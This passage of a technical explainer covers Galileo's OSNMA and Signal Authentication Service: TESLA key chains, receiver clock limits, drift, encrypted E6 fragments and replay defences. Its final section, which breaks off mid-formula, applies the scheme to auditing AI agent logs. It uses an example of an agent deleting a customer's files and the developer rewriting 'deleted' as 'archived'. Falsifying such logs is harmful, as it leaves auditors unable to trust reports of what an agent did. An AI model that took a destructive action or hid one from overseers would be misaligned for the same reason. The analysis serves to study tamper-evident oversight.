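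OSNMA has an alert message for failures that none of these procedures can handle. A receiver that verifies an alert must stop using OSNMA, delete all its stored cryptographic material, including the Merkle root, and connect to the Service Centre's server. The receiver can check the alert against the Merkle tree instead of a signature, so the alert would still work if someone had stolen the private signing key. Recovery requires an internet connection because the satellites do not broadcast the Merkle root.

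The Service Centre also publishes notices for users, aiming to announce planned changes at least 48 hours ahead and unplanned ones within 30 hours of confirming the event or updating the keys. Thirty hours is a long time to keep relying on a leaked key, so receivers need to act on the flags in the signal rather than wait for a notice.

### What a valid tag does not cover

OSNMA authenticates the navigation data but not the signal's arrival time or the distance measured from it. The European Union's guidelines therefore state that a position calculated from unverified distances "cannot be considered authenticated". Fernandez-Hernandez's presentation for the European Commission, *Galileo OSNMA*, also warns that attackers can spoof a position based on authentic data. OSNMA leaves authentication of the arrival time and distance to the Signal Authentication Service, which is still in testing.

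Galileo's navigation data carry a TESLA tag rather than a digital signature, and the tag covers only the data. Some descriptions of the service are imprecise about this. For example, GPS World's *Galileo OSNMA authentification service now operational* describes a digital signature that lets receivers verify that the signal comes from Galileo.

OSNMA makes replay harder. Without it, much of the navigation message is predictable, so an attacker can generate a false signal in advance. Nobody outside the system can predict the tags and new keys, so the attacker has to receive those bits before sending them on, or guess them as they arrive. The guidelines suggest that receivers look for signs of this, and for unusual signal power, sudden jumps in position, and signals that arrive from the wrong direction. A vehicle can also compare its satellite-derived position with its odometer.

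A valid tag does not show that the data are correct. If a fault on the ground caused a satellite to send an inaccurate orbit, the tag would still be valid. OSNMA also authenticates data from satellites whose status is "unhealthy", so receivers have to check the health flags separately.

The European Union does not guarantee that a position calculated with OSNMA is authentic, because that depends on the receiver. It has no plans to certify receivers for the service, and its terms exclude safety-critical uses unless a certified or otherwise legally approved system supplements OSNMA.

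### From public test to regular service

The first designs for OSNMA date from 2013. In November 2021, Galileo became the first satellite navigation system to broadcast an open authentication signal. EUSPA ran a public test in which manufacturers tried OSNMA with live signals, and declared the service operational on 24 July 2025.

The service has met its performance targets since then, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's first quarterly report on OSNMA and its *Galileo Performance Reports for Q1 2026 are now available!* (2026). One target is that users anywhere in the world can receive fresh tags for four or more satellites in each 30-second period at least 95% of the time. Another is that a receiver with OSNMA can use the same satellites as one without it 95% of the time. These figures measure whether the tags are available, not how many attacks receivers have detected.

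The widest known adoption of OSNMA has come from regulation. Since December 2025, every newly registered truck and bus in the EU has had to carry an OSNMA-equipped smart tachograph, a device that records driving times. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) also mentions timing equipment from the Japanese company Furuno, a low-power chip from Qualinx for wearables and asset trackers, and a Romanian requirement for Galileo-authenticated positioning in new patrol vessels. In July 2026, the Centre reported that Oscilloquartz had added OSNMA to its timing equipment for critical infrastructure.

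Older receivers ignore the authentication field and work as before, so users gain protection only when they buy new equipment or update a receiver that supports the service. The next planned version will cover more of Galileo's data and add tags for GPS navigation data. Fernandez-Hernandez's timetable puts that version after 2027.

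## The timing condition and how it can break

Receipt safety, the condition that a message and its tag arrived before their key was released, is the one part of TESLA's security that a receiver cannot check by calculation alone. The receiver also needs a clock with a reliable limit on its error. The clock must be independent, meaning that the party under suspicion cannot set it or slow it down.

An ordinary TESLA sender can fit the disclosure delay to its network, but Galileo uses one fixed schedule worldwide, so each receiver must keep a clock accurate enough for that schedule. Anderson and colleagues, the Stanford researchers who divided TESLA's security argument into three parts, work out how accurate the clock must be.

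### The acceptance rule and its proof

The satellites' schedule fixes the disclosure delay Θ, the shortest time between the last bit of a tag, or of its message if that ends later, and the first bit of the key. The receiver's clock has an offset θ, which is its reading minus Galileo time. An event at Galileo time t therefore gets the reading

τ = t + θ

θ is positive when the clock is fast and negative when it is slow. The receiver cannot observe θ directly, but it can have a lower bound on it, −B. If B is 10 seconds, the clock is less than 10 seconds slow.

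Let t_k be the scheduled release time of the key. The receiver notes the reading τ at which both the message and its tag have arrived, and accepts them only if

τ < t_k − B

The proof that this rule is sufficient takes three lines:

1. t + θ < t_k − B, putting t + θ in place of τ.
2. t < t_k − (B + θ), moving θ to the other side.
3. t < t_k, because θ is greater than −B, which makes B + θ positive.

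The message and tag therefore arrived before the release, whatever route they took and however long someone held them up on the way.

The proof assumes that the key holder keeps to the schedule and that the clock never goes outside the limit B. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that no physical clock is that dependable. If the limit holds only with high probability, security is lower by the corresponding amount. They also simulated the rule with clocks up to 2Θ fast or slow and found no accepted forgery as long as the clock was within its limits. The simulation confirms the algebra, but it cannot show whether a real clock stays within its limits.

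### An example with a ten-second margin

Suppose a genuine tag finishes arriving at 12:00:00 and the satellites release its key at 12:00:30, so Θ is 30 seconds. This example ignores the signal's travel time, which is less than a tenth of a second. If B is 10 seconds, the receiver accepts only items that its own clock stamps before 12:00:20. An item that arrives at 12:00:31 could be a forgery, because the key has been public for a second by then.

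| Receiver's clock | Stamp on the genuine item (arrives 12:00:00) | Stamp on the late item (arrives 12:00:31) |
|---|---|---|
| correct | 12:00:00, accepted | 12:00:31, rejected |
| 10 seconds slow | 11:59:50, accepted | 12:00:21, rejected |
| 12 seconds slow | 11:59:48, accepted | 12:00:19, accepted |
| 25 seconds fast | 12:00:25, rejected | 12:00:56, rejected |

The clock that is 10 seconds slow is still safe. An item that arrives exactly when the satellites release the key gets the stamp 12:00:20, which just misses the cut-off, and anything that arrives later misses it too.

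With the clock 12 seconds slow, the receiver's timing check accepts anything that arrives before 12:00:32, two seconds after the key became public. A forgery made with that key also passes the other checks, so the receiver gives no warning.

The forgery gets through because the clock is 12 seconds slow and the receiver allowed for less. If the receiver had set B to 12 seconds, its cut-off would have been 12:00:18, and it would have rejected the late item.

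A fast clock cannot make the receiver accept a forgery, because it makes every message appear to arrive later than it did. If the clock is fast enough, the receiver rejects genuine messages, as in the last row. These false alarms are a nuisance, but they alert the user to a problem. A slow clock causes no rejections, so the user has no reason to check it.

### Why the design allows half the disclosure delay either way

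A larger B protects against slower clocks, but it also moves the cut-off closer to the genuine messages. In the tightest case, a genuine item arrives exactly Θ before the key, and the receiver accepts it only if θ is less than Θ − B. The rule is therefore safe and free of false alarms when

−B < θ < Θ − B

This range is Θ wide whatever the value of B, so changing B only moves the range up or down. In the example it runs from 10 seconds slow to 20 seconds fast. If a clock is as likely to lose time as to gain it, the sensible choice is to centre the range on zero by setting B to Θ/2:

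−Θ/2 < θ < Θ/2

A receiver could instead set B equal to Θ and tolerate a clock that is almost Θ slow. It would then reject the tightest genuine messages whenever its clock was even slightly fast. Anderson and colleagues put the chance of a false alarm at 50% for a clock that was correct when last set. They suggest that moving the range may still help if the receiver's clock is known to drift in one direction. (The paper prints the cut-off for this alternative as t_k, with no margin, which would be unsafe with a slow clock. A cut-off of t_k − Θ fits the accompanying diagram and the 50% figure.)

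### Why the satellites cannot set the clock that checks them

An ordinary satellite receiver corrects its clock using satellite signals. In OSNMA this would be circular, because the receiver needs the clock to detect signals that arrive late. If it set the clock from a late signal, the clock would be slow by the same amount, and the signal would appear to be on time.

Authenticating the navigation data does not solve the problem, because the tag does not cover the signal's arrival time. The European Union's receiver guidelines therefore warn that it is risky for a receiver to reset its clock to a time computed from authenticated data.

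A receiver's own estimate of its accuracy may not reveal that its time is wrong either. *A Conditional Timing Protection Level* (2026) analyses a recording from JammerTest 2024, where false signals were broadcast to test receivers. The signals shifted one receiver's time by about 1.01 milliseconds while it reported an accuracy of 51 nanoseconds or better, so the actual error was about 20,000 times the reported one. An error of a millisecond is negligible for OSNMA, which tolerates errors of several seconds.

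Authenticating the ranging signal would make false timing harder to produce, but it would not make the satellites an independent source of time. In *First Galileo SAS Authenticated Time Solution*, Galan-Figueras, Fernandez-Hernandez and colleagues (2026) computed a receiver's clock error from test transmissions of Galileo's Signal Authentication Service, but explicitly left out advanced replay attacks that shift the receiver's time.

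### Why synchronisation has to go both ways

Narula and Humphreys (2017) prove in *Requirements for Secure Clock Synchronization* that no one-way method, and therefore no broadcast time signal, is secure against added delay, because the receiver cannot distinguish a delay from an error in its own clock.

Suppose a time signal sent at 12:00:00 arrives when the receiver's clock reads 12:00:05. The clock may be 5 seconds fast and the signal on time, the clock may be correct and the signal 5 seconds late, or the clock may be 5 seconds slow and the signal 10 seconds late. The distance to the transmitter gives the normal travel time but does not rule out an extra delay.

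A signal cannot arrive before it is transmitted, so the receiver can conclude that its clock is at most 5 seconds fast. But security depends on a limit to how slow the clock can be, which the signal does not provide.

A message in the other direction supplies it. The receiver sends a query to a time server when its own clock reads τ₁. The server receives the query at t₂ and replies at t₃, and the reply arrives when the receiver's clock reads τ₄. Neither message can arrive before its sender sends it, so

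−(t₂ − τ₁) < θ < τ₄ − t₃

The query gives the left limit, and the reply gives the right limit. For example, the receiver sends its query when its clock reads 12:00:00.0. The server receives it at 12:00:03.2 and replies at 12:00:03.3, and the reply arrives when the receiver's clock reads 12:00:00.5. The receiver's clock is therefore between 2.8 and 3.2 seconds slow.

If the query had taken 5 seconds longer to reach the server, the limits would have been 2.8 and 8.2 seconds, which still include the true error of about 3 seconds. Because a delay in either direction widens the range and cannot exclude the true value, it may make a good clock fail the check but cannot make a bad one pass.

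Ordinary network synchronisation assumes that both messages took equally long, so it uses the midpoint of the range as its estimate. A delay in one direction shifts the midpoint by half the delay. Network Time Security, the authenticated version of the internet's standard time protocol, protects the times written in the messages, but cryptography cannot prevent someone from delaying the messages. Anderson and colleagues therefore use the limits of the range to decide whether a correction is safe. If the range is wider than Θ, no correction is provably safe, and the receiver has to stop authenticating messages. A receiver that keeps running after a failed synchronisation loses the guarantee.

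Secure time synchronisation requires a round trip, but a round trip is not always enough. Narula and Humphreys show that the Precision Time Protocol, a two-way protocol for very accurate network timing, fails one of their conditions for security. *Encryption is Futile* (2018) concludes that synchronisation over a network can be either highly precise or secure against delays, but not both. This trade-off hardly affects OSNMA, which needs little precision. The European Union estimates in its guidelines that secure network time is usually accurate to tens of milliseconds over the public internet.

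### How drift limits the time between checks

A clock starts to drift as soon as the receiver has set it, so B grows with time:

B(T) = B₀ + D(T)

Here B₀ is the most the clock could be slow just after a check, T is the time since that check, and D(T) is the most the clock can drift in that time. The next check is due before B(T) reaches Θ/2. The same calculation for a fast clock gives a second deadline, and the receiver should meet the earlier one.

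In the time server example, the receiver can correct its clock by 3.0 seconds, the midpoint of the range. The remaining error is at most 0.2 seconds either way. If Θ is 30 seconds, the clock can drift by another 14.8 seconds. A clock accurate to one part per million drifts by at most 0.086 seconds a day, so the next check is due within 171 days. For a clock accurate to 20 parts per million, it is due in less than nine days.

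Anderson and colleagues expect a car with a constant internet connection to use a cheap clock and check it often. An aircraft may have no such connection, so it would need a low-drift clock and a check at each scheduled maintenance. In both cases the clock has to keep running while the receiver is off.

### What OSNMA requires

The official receiver guidelines set two limits for OSNMA's normal tags, which have a 30-second delay. The receiver's clock must be within 15 seconds of Galileo time, and the time in the received signal must be within 15 seconds of that clock. These limits are in issue 1.3 (January 2024), which the European GNSS Service Centre lists as the version in force.

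If both limits hold, the clock is less than 15 seconds slow and the signal is less than 15 seconds behind the clock. The signal is therefore less than 30 seconds late, and the satellites cannot have released the key yet.

For the slow tags, whose keys arrive 330 seconds later, both limits are 165 seconds. A receiver that cannot meet even these limits must not use OSNMA. A receiver that starts up with no time estimate must first get one from an external clock or a secure network connection.

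Shorter descriptions of the requirement can mislead. Damy (2026), in *Development of an OSNMA user implementation*, tells developers that the receiver must be synchronised "within 30 sec or 5 min", and Fernandez-Hernandez gives an accuracy of 30 to 300 seconds. Thirty seconds is the full width of the permitted range, from 15 seconds slow to 15 seconds fast. A developer who allowed 30 seconds in each direction would lose the guarantee. If the clock were 20 seconds slow, a signal 32 seconds late would seem only 12 seconds late, and the receiver would accept it even though the key was already public.

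A receiver with a poor clock cannot use the slow tags to qualify for the normal ones. A valid slow tag shows that the signal was less than 330 seconds late, but it could still have been more than 30 seconds late. The receiver has to keep waiting for the slow keys until it gets more accurate time from an independent source. Its authenticated data are also less fresh. The European Union's service definition sets a target of newly authenticated data for a position every 30 seconds for users of normal tags and every 240 seconds for users of slow tags.

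### Two years between workshop visits

The smart tachograph in new EU trucks and buses is a demanding case, because a workshop may reset its clock only once every two years. Ardizzon, Laurenti and colleagues (2025), in *Crystal Oscillators in OSNMA-Enabled Receivers*, calculated how far commercial clocks could drift in that time without outside correction.

They concentrated on quartz oscillators that compensate for temperature, which typically cost between €1 and €10. Temperature still causes some error, and the crystal's frequency also changes with age. For periods of a year or more, the largest possible error is

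E = Y_temp × T + ½ × Y_age × (T₀ + T²/T₀)

where T is the time since the reset, Y_temp is the largest frequency error due to temperature, and Y_age is the largest due to ageing over a reference period T₀, here one year. Many of the oscillators have limits of 0.5 parts per million for temperature and 1 for ageing. Over two years, this gives 3.5 parts per million of a year, or 110 seconds.

| Clock | Largest error after two years | How long it stays within 15 seconds | How long it stays within 165 seconds |
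|---|---|---|---|
| Best temperature-compensated model | 71 seconds | 174 days | 3.6 years |
| Typical temperature-compensated model | 110 seconds | 116 days | 2.6 years |
| Worst temperature-compensated model | 426 seconds | 29 days | 0.9 years |
| Low-power clocks for devices that switch off | 16 to 59 minutes | 3 to 12 days | 35 to 127 days |

Twelve of the 15 temperature-compensated models stay within 165 seconds for the full two years, but none stays within 15 seconds. An offline tachograph with a typical clock could therefore use normal tags for about the first four months and would need slow tags for the rest of the two years. The longer wait for slow tags probably matters little for a record that inspectors read later. A navigation system that needs fresh data would have to check its clock more often.

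Ardizzon and colleagues took these figures from manufacturers' data sheets and did not test any clocks. They cautiously add the worst temperature error to the worst ageing error, but they also assume that the workshop's reset leaves no significant error in the clock's rate. They put the typical rate error of an uncalibrated oscillator at 1 to 2 parts per million. An error of 1 part per million adds 63 seconds over two years, which would raise the typical clock's error from 110 seconds to 173, beyond even the limit for slow tags. The workshop therefore has to measure and correct the clock's rate as well as set the time.

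All these limits hold only if nobody has tampered with the clock, and the proof by Anderson and colleagues assumes that the attacker cannot do so. In a truck, that assumption holds only if the clock is physically protected, because the driver or operator has access to the vehicle and may want to falsify the record. The European Union's guidelines suggest anti-tampering measures for the receiver and its antenna, and the clock needs them too.

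## Encrypted signal fragments published before their key: ACAS, now SAS

OSNMA does not protect the ranging code that the receiver uses to measure distance. This code is public on the open signals, so a forger can generate it with any timing. If the satellite encrypts the code, a forger cannot generate it in advance. Reading it off the air is also difficult, because the signal is weaker than the background noise when it reaches the ground.

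But the receiver needs the code too, because it finds the signal by looking for a known pattern. Governments can give secret keys to a limited group of authorised users, but this is rarely feasible for an open service. A receiver could also record the signal and send it to a trusted server for checking, but it would need a connection for every position fix.

*Semiassisted Signal Authentication for Galileo* (Fernandez-Hernandez, Winkel and colleagues, 2023) proposes a "semi-assisted" method in which the receiver downloads encrypted pieces of the future code, and the satellites broadcast the key only after transmitting that code. This lets a receiver work offline for days without holding any secret.

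According to *Beyond OSNMA* (Fernandez-Hernandez, 2026), a 2017 EU decision provided for signal authentication as a paid service with private keys. The semi-assisted version became the Assisted Commercial Authentication Service (ACAS). In 2024 the EU decided to offer it for free, and it is now called the Signal Authentication Service (SAS).

SAS uses equipment that Galileo already had. The satellites transmit the E6 signal in a separate frequency band from E1, which carries OSNMA. Its E6-B component carries data, and its E6-C component is a pilot signal for ranging. The satellites could originally encrypt both components or neither. Engineers have since changed the satellites' software to encrypt E6-C alone, which leaves E6-B open for Galileo's free High Accuracy Service.

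### From a sealed fragment to a measured distance

Suppose a receiver goes online on Monday and needs to check its position on Wednesday at noon, Galileo time. The times below are approximate.

| Time | What Galileo does | What the receiver does |
|---|---|---|
| before Monday | encrypts fragments of Wednesday's E6-C code and publishes them on a server | nothing |
| Monday | supplies the files | downloads the sealed fragments, with the satellite and time for each |
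| Wednesday, 12:00:00 | transmits the E6-C code | records a snapshot of a few hundredths of a second |
| Wednesday, 12:00:51 to 12:01:00 | broadcasts the OSNMA key | verifies the key against the key chain |
| just after 12:01:00 | nothing further | decrypts the fragments and looks for them in the snapshot |

The official name for a sealed fragment is a re-encrypted code sequence, because the E6-C code is itself the product of encryption and the server encrypts it a second time. The server does not use the OSNMA key K directly for this. It uses

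K′ = SHA-256(K)

where SHA-256 is a standard hash function. K′ is then the key for AES-256, a standard cipher. Once the satellites disclose K, the receiver computes K′ in the same way and decrypts the fragment.

Because of the extra hash, the server can prepare the fragments from a list of K′ values, without the OSNMA key chain, as Fernandez-Hernandez, Cancela and colleagues (2022) point out in *Semi-Assisted Signal Authentication Based on Galileo ACAS*. A thief with that list could open the fragments early but could not use it to compute OSNMA tags, because K′ does not reveal K.

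The receiver finds the fragment by correlation. It slides the fragment along the snapshot, multiplies the values that line up, and adds the products. Suppose the fragment has seven symbols, called chips:

+1 +1 +1 −1 −1 +1 −1

and the snapshot has ten:

−1 +1 +1 +1 +1 −1 −1 +1 −1 +1

| First snapshot value used | Sum of the seven products |
|---|---|
| 1st | −1 |
| 2nd | 1 |
| 3rd | 7 |
| 4th | −1 |

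The fragment therefore begins at the third value. The receiver gets the time of transmission from the downloaded file and the time of arrival from the position of the peak, and the difference gives the distance. In a real snapshot, noise hides every individual chip, but an eight-millisecond fragment has 40,920 chips. When the receiver sums over all of them, the noise largely cancels out while the matches add up.

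A peak shows that the encrypted signal was in the snapshot. The receiver still has to check whether the E6 distance agrees with the E1 measurement that it uses for normal navigation. It first allows for differences between the two signals in the satellite, the receiver and the upper atmosphere, which delays E6 about 1.5 times as much as E1. The 2022 design accepts the E1 measurement if

|measured E6 distance − distance expected from E1| ≤ k × σ

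where σ is the standard deviation of the error in this comparison and k sets the strictness. If the errors follow a normal distribution, k = 2 accepts about 95% of genuine measurements and k = 3 accepts 99.7%. Every satellite used for the position must pass. With five satellites and independent errors, k = 2 would reject a genuine position almost a quarter of the time, and k = 3 about 1.5% of the time.

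In *Implementation Considerations for ACAS and Simulation Results*, Winkel, Fernandez-Hernandez and O'Driscoll (2023) used measurements of the upper atmosphere and found that large errors were more common than a normal distribution predicts. They estimate that the atmosphere and signal reflections can each add around 10 metres to the difference between the E1 and E6 measurements. Comparing the two therefore cannot reliably detect an attacker who shifts a distance by only a few metres.

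### How the order differs from OSNMA

In OSNMA, the receiver can read the navigation data at once and later uses the key to check who sent them. In SAS, Galileo first distributes encrypted signal fragments that the receiver cannot read. The receiver then records a snapshot as its evidence before anyone outside the system can decrypt the corresponding fragment. An AI test follows the same order if its encrypted answers are distributed before the models respond.

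Because the encrypted fragments are published before their key, the receiver does not need to store any secrets. Someone who takes it apart finds only encrypted fragments that anyone can download, old signal snapshots, and keys that the satellites have already broadcast.

SAS still depends on receipt safety. The receiver must record its snapshot before the key is released, because after that anyone can decrypt the fragment and generate a perfect E6-C signal. A stored snapshot, like any TESLA transcript, is not proof to a third party without independent evidence of when the receiver recorded it.

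The receiver needs the time for two purposes. The first is to capture the fragment in its snapshot, which requires the time to within a fraction of a second. The receiver can take this time from the E1 signal, and if it is wrong, the snapshot misses the fragment and the check fails. The second is to establish that the key was still secret, which requires an independent clock. If that clock is slow, the receiver can accept a forgery.

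The specification lets the key arrive in the same 30-second sub-frame as the fragment, in the next one, or eleven sub-frames later, with a safety margin of a few seconds in each case. The queries to the prototype server that Fernandez-Hernandez describes in his 2026 presentation fix the delay at the shortest of these. This gives users a quicker result but can leave only a few seconds between a fragment and its key. A clock almost 15 seconds slow still satisfies OSNMA's normal limit but would be unsafe for a fragment sent just before its key.

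### Delay, storage and regular downloads

With the shortest setting, a receiver can authenticate a measurement within seconds of recording it, but a new key arrives only every 30 seconds, which is too slow for some uses. The specification allows a fragment as often as every 200 milliseconds, so a receiver can check many moments with the same key, but only after that key arrives.

The storage needs are modest for occasional checks. Fernandez-Hernandez, Winkel and colleagues (2026), in *Prototyping Galileo Signal Authentication Service*, work through the case of a receiver that checks ten satellites every 30 seconds with eight-millisecond fragments. Each chip takes one bit, so one position requires

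10 satellites × 8 milliseconds × 5,115 chips per millisecond = 409,200 bits

or about 51 kilobytes. A day's supply is 147.5 megabytes, and a week's is about one gigabyte. Each snapshot takes another 200 kilobytes, which the receiver can delete after the check. At the highest rate in the specification, with 16-millisecond fragments every 200 milliseconds, the same ten satellites would need about 44 gigabytes a day.

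A receiver can currently download at most seven days of fragments. After that it has to go online again or do without signal authentication. The files must also include corrections for each satellite's small timing difference between E1 and E6, because the authenticated navigation data do not contain them. Galileo will sign all the files digitally.

Receivers also need hardware for the E6 band, which basic receivers lack. Encryption also prevents existing users from tracking E6-C if their receivers don't support SAS. They can use E6-B instead, but Fernandez-Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge that this may make their most precise measurements, those of the E6 carrier wave, less reliable.

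Galileo can add a random delay to each fragment, and the receiver learns the delay only from the key. An attacker then cannot jam only the few milliseconds that the fragment covers, but the receiver has to record a longer snapshot.

### Why the genuine signal has to arrive first

Encryption does not prevent a replay attack, because the replayed signal contains the genuine fragment, so the receiver still finds a peak. If the attacker replays E1 and E6 together, the two distances also agree. Winkel and colleagues expect such an attack to defeat the basic SAS check.

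Their defence assumes that the genuine signal always reaches the receiver first, because making a copy takes time. A receiver that finds two signals can therefore raise an alarm and use the earlier one. This assumption can fail in two ways. If a building blocks the direct path and the receiver gets only a reflection, a copy may arrive before the reflection. Winkel and colleagues consider this too rare for an attacker to count on. The attacker may also block the genuine signal or cancel it with an opposing one, so that the receiver finds only the copy.

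Looking for an earlier signal can take a lot of computing. If the receiver's time is uncertain by 30 seconds, a full search of E6 means testing about 24 billion combinations of arrival time and frequency. Because the open E1 code repeats every four milliseconds, the receiver can instead search one repetition for a second signal and, if it finds one, check only the corresponding places in E6. That leaves about 7,500 places to check for each signal, but this method fails if the attacker has cancelled the genuine signal on E1.

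Winkel and colleagues sort the defences into three levels.

| Level | What the receiver does | Main remaining weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | finds the fragment in E6 and compares E6 with E1 | replay on both frequencies, spoofing between fragments |
| 2 | also monitors signal strength and its own clock's drift, and searches for an earlier signal starting from E1 | replay by an attacker who also cancels the genuine E1 signal, spoofing between fragments |
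| 3 | also searches all of E6, checks the signal between fragments and gets OSNMA data over the internet | jamming |

Even the third level depends on the genuine E6 signal reaching the receiver. The semi-assisted design was meant to let receivers work offline, and this level gives up some of that ability, although the OSNMA data need far less bandwidth than the fragments.

The same researchers simulated a receiver with a weak signal, reflections and a disturbed upper atmosphere. Without an attack, it detected 99.95% of 100,000 fragments. They then simulated a false signal that lined up with the genuine one, grew stronger and moved away from it. A receiver that always chose the strongest signal followed the false one. A receiver that chose the earliest was also misled at first but returned to the genuine signal after some minutes. The simulation covered one satellite and an attack that the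 researchers consider very difficult to carry out in practice.

### Tests with real encrypted signals

Galileo had encrypted E6 before the 2025 SAS tests. In *First Galileo Commercial Service Demonstration with Encrypted Signals*, EUSPA reports that a team tracked encrypted E6-B and E6-C for the planned commercial service. The SAS tests were the first to run the whole semi-assisted process on a live encrypted signal.

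On 4 June 2025, a single satellite, E14, transmitted encrypted E6-C for 1 hour and 36 minutes. Ramírez, Cancela and colleagues describe the test in *Looking into the Galileo Signal Authentication Service*. A prototype server prepared the fragments beforehand. A prototype receiver recorded a snapshot every 30 seconds, took the keys from the satellite signal and decrypted the 16-millisecond fragments in real time. It kept measuring its distance to E14 throughout the transmission. A commercial receiver beside it lost E6-C and switched to E6-B, which confirmed that the encryption was on.

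The prototype also calculated a stable position, but it used an encrypted signal from one satellite and open signals from several others. Ramírez and colleagues state that a position calculated from such a mixture cannot count as authentic. The test showed that the server's fragments, the satellite's signal and the OSNMA keys matched, but it did not include a spoofing attack.

A second team in Barcelona used the same transmission to try different settings. Terris-Gallego, López-Salcedo and colleagues, in *Testing Galileo SAS with Encrypted Signal-in-Space*, found the signal with every fragment length from 1 to 16 milliseconds:

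| Fragment length | Signal-to-noise ratio after correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 ms | 15.4 dB |
| 2 ms | 18.7 dB |
| 4 ms | 22.1 dB |
| 8 ms | 25.3 dB |
| 16 ms | 28.5 dB |

An increase of three decibels is a doubling, so the ratio roughly doubles when the fragment length doubles, as theory predicts. Longer fragments make weak signals easier to find but take more storage. The team also tested fragments 200 milliseconds apart and the two shorter key delays, but not the longest delay.

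In the case the team analysed, the E1 and E6 distances differed by about 6.15 metres. The team had no final threshold for this difference because it still needed a more accurate model of the errors. Its equipment also got the OSNMA keys from an internet service and processed the recordings afterwards, so the test was further from normal use than the one with the prototype receiver.

The Barcelona group has since released its method as free software. In *SASlib*, Terris-Gallego, Sarda-Marti and colleagues describe a Python library that downloads the files, controls the recording, decrypts the fragments and looks for the signal. They ran it on the June 2025 recordings and got results consistent with the original ones, which checks the software but adds no evidence about the signal. The library requires four authenticated satellites for an authenticated position, and only two were transmitting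 encrypted E6-C at the time.

Galileo passed that number on 16 September 2026, when five satellites transmitted encrypted E6-C over Europe for two hours. Receivers in Andøya, Norway, and at an ESA laboratory in the Netherlands calculated their positions from these signals, according to ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* (2026). EUSPA's *Galileo achieves first-ever civil authenticated GNSS position using Signal Authentication Service (SAS)* (2026) calls this the first civil satellite position with both the data and the ranging authenticated.

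The Norwegian receivers were at Jammertest, a yearly event where the authorities launch hundreds of jamming and spoofing attacks on equipment that participants bring. ESA reports that the encrypted signal remained reliable there, but gives no figures for accuracy, missed fragments or detected attacks. It also does not say whether the attacks included a replay on both E1 and E6, which defeats the basic check. ESA claims that SAS and OSNMA will let receivers detect and reject a wide range of spoofing attacks. This fits the published analysis better than the statement by Joerg Hahn, ESA's head of Galileo engineering, that with the two services users "will know they can trust the position their device is showing", which is too strong for a receiver that does not search for an earlier signal.

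### Status and timetable

Long-term encryption of E6-C began on 3 December 2025 on E14 and E18, two satellites from Galileo's third launch (L3). They ended up in elliptical orbits, and Galileo lists them as unusable for normal navigation. EUSPA announced the encryption in Service Notice #21, an amendment to the official description of Galileo's services.

According to an undated update in EUSPA's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway*, encryption is due to start on the remaining satellites before the end of the year and finish within 2026. Three of the oldest satellites, GSAT0101 to GSAT0103, are exempt. EUSPA will give further details in new versions of Service Notice #21.

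SAS is still a test service. Its first phase was due to start in 2024, but the dates have slipped several times. The 2026 paper on the prototypes says the initial service will be declared at the end of 2026 in one place and in early 2027 in another, while Fernandez-Hernandez's presentation gives only early 2027. ESA wrote in September 2026 that validation and accreditation would take place during 2027, before the declaration, which makes an early date unlikely. Manufacturers also need the official interface document and receiver guidelines, which EUSPA has promised for the coming months. Until then, the most recent public specification is a 2024 conference paper.

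## Who is trusted with the key: satellites compared with AI audits

Galileo's tags, key chains and clock checks protect a receiver from anyone who tampers with a message on its way from the satellite, but not from Galileo's own operators, who know every key in advance. This matters little to a ship's navigator, who already relies on the operators for the satellites' orbits. An auditor of an AI developer is in a worse position, because the developer writes the log and may also hold the key.

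### Five premises behind a Galileo message

Anyone who relies on authenticated navigation data is relying on an argument with five premises:

1. The key holder is honest. Galileo's operators do not tag false data or give anyone a key early.
2. The operators fixed the keys in advance. The signed root key commits them to one chain, so they cannot choose a new key later to suit a message.
3. Each tag arrived before its key, according to an independent clock.
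4. The receiver takes the stream directly from the satellites, on a schedule that it knows, and so notices gaps.
5. The authenticated data are accurate.

If the operators are honest, the keys are fixed and the data arrive on time, the receiver can be sure that the data came from Galileo and that nobody altered them. Receiving the data directly ensures that nothing is missing. The data's accuracy depends on how well the operators measure the orbits and clocks, not on cryptography.

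An AI developer could use the same arrangement for an agent's log by tagging each entry, sending it to an outside auditor and releasing the key a day later. The developer can commit to its keys in advance as Galileo does, by signing a root key and giving it to the auditor at the start.

Timely arrival is also within reach, and is easier than for a satellite receiver, because the developer and the auditor have a two-way connection. They can choose their own disclosure delay. Anderson and colleagues give a safe value:

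Θ = (t₂ − τ₁) + D

The auditor sends a query when its clock reads τ₁, and the developer receives it at t₂ by its own clock. If the auditor's clock can drift by at most D during the session, a delay of t₂ − τ₁ + D is safe. For example, if the query leaves at 12:00:00.0 and arrives at 12:00:03.2, and the clock can drift by one second, the safe delay is 4.2 seconds. An attacker who holds up the query only makes the delay longer. But the developer, who holds the key, also supplies t₂, and a dishonest developer could report an earlier time. The auditor therefore needs a clock set from another source.

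An auditor is much less able than a satellite receiver to detect missing messages. Satellites transmit to every receiver in sight every 30 seconds, but an agent's log entries follow no fixed schedule and pass through software that the developer runs, so the auditor may never learn of a gap. It is no easier to ensure that the entries are accurate, because the developer can tag false entries as readily as true ones.

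### When the developer holds the key

The proof by Anderson and colleagues covers an attacker who keeps perfect time, computes forgeries instantly and could even be in orbit beside the satellite. But that attacker has to wait for the key, and the clock check detects the delay. A developer who has the key does not have to wait, so the proof does not apply in that case.

Suppose an agent deletes a customer's files at 09:10 on Tuesday. The developer sends the auditor its tagged entries at the end of every hour and releases Tuesday's key at noon on Wednesday. At some point, the developer decides to change "deleted" to "archived".

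| When the developer sends the false entry | Does its tag match? | What the auditor can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday at 10:00, in place of the true one | yes | nothing |
| Tuesday afternoon, as a replacement | yes | a conflict with the copy from 10:00 |
| after noon on Wednesday, as a replacement | yes | a conflict with the copy from 10:00, and a late arrival |

The tag always matches because the developer can compute one for any text. The replacement even passes TESLA's timing check on Tuesday afternoon, since the key is still secret. The auditor can detect the replacement only by comparing it with the earlier copy. The same comparison would work if the developer had sent the entries without tags, so delayed disclosure gives the auditor no extra protection against the developer.

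A tag that arrives in time shows only that someone who knew the key made it. The navigator wants to know whether the message came from Galileo, and the tag shows this because only Galileo knew the key. The auditor already accepts that the log came from the developer. She wants to know whether the developer has changed it, and the tag doesn't show that.

What binds the developer is the auditor's early receipt of a commitment. She does not need a readable copy, so the developer can keep the contents confidential until someone has a reason to examine them. The time in which the developer can rewrite an entry undetected is

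W = t_c − t_e

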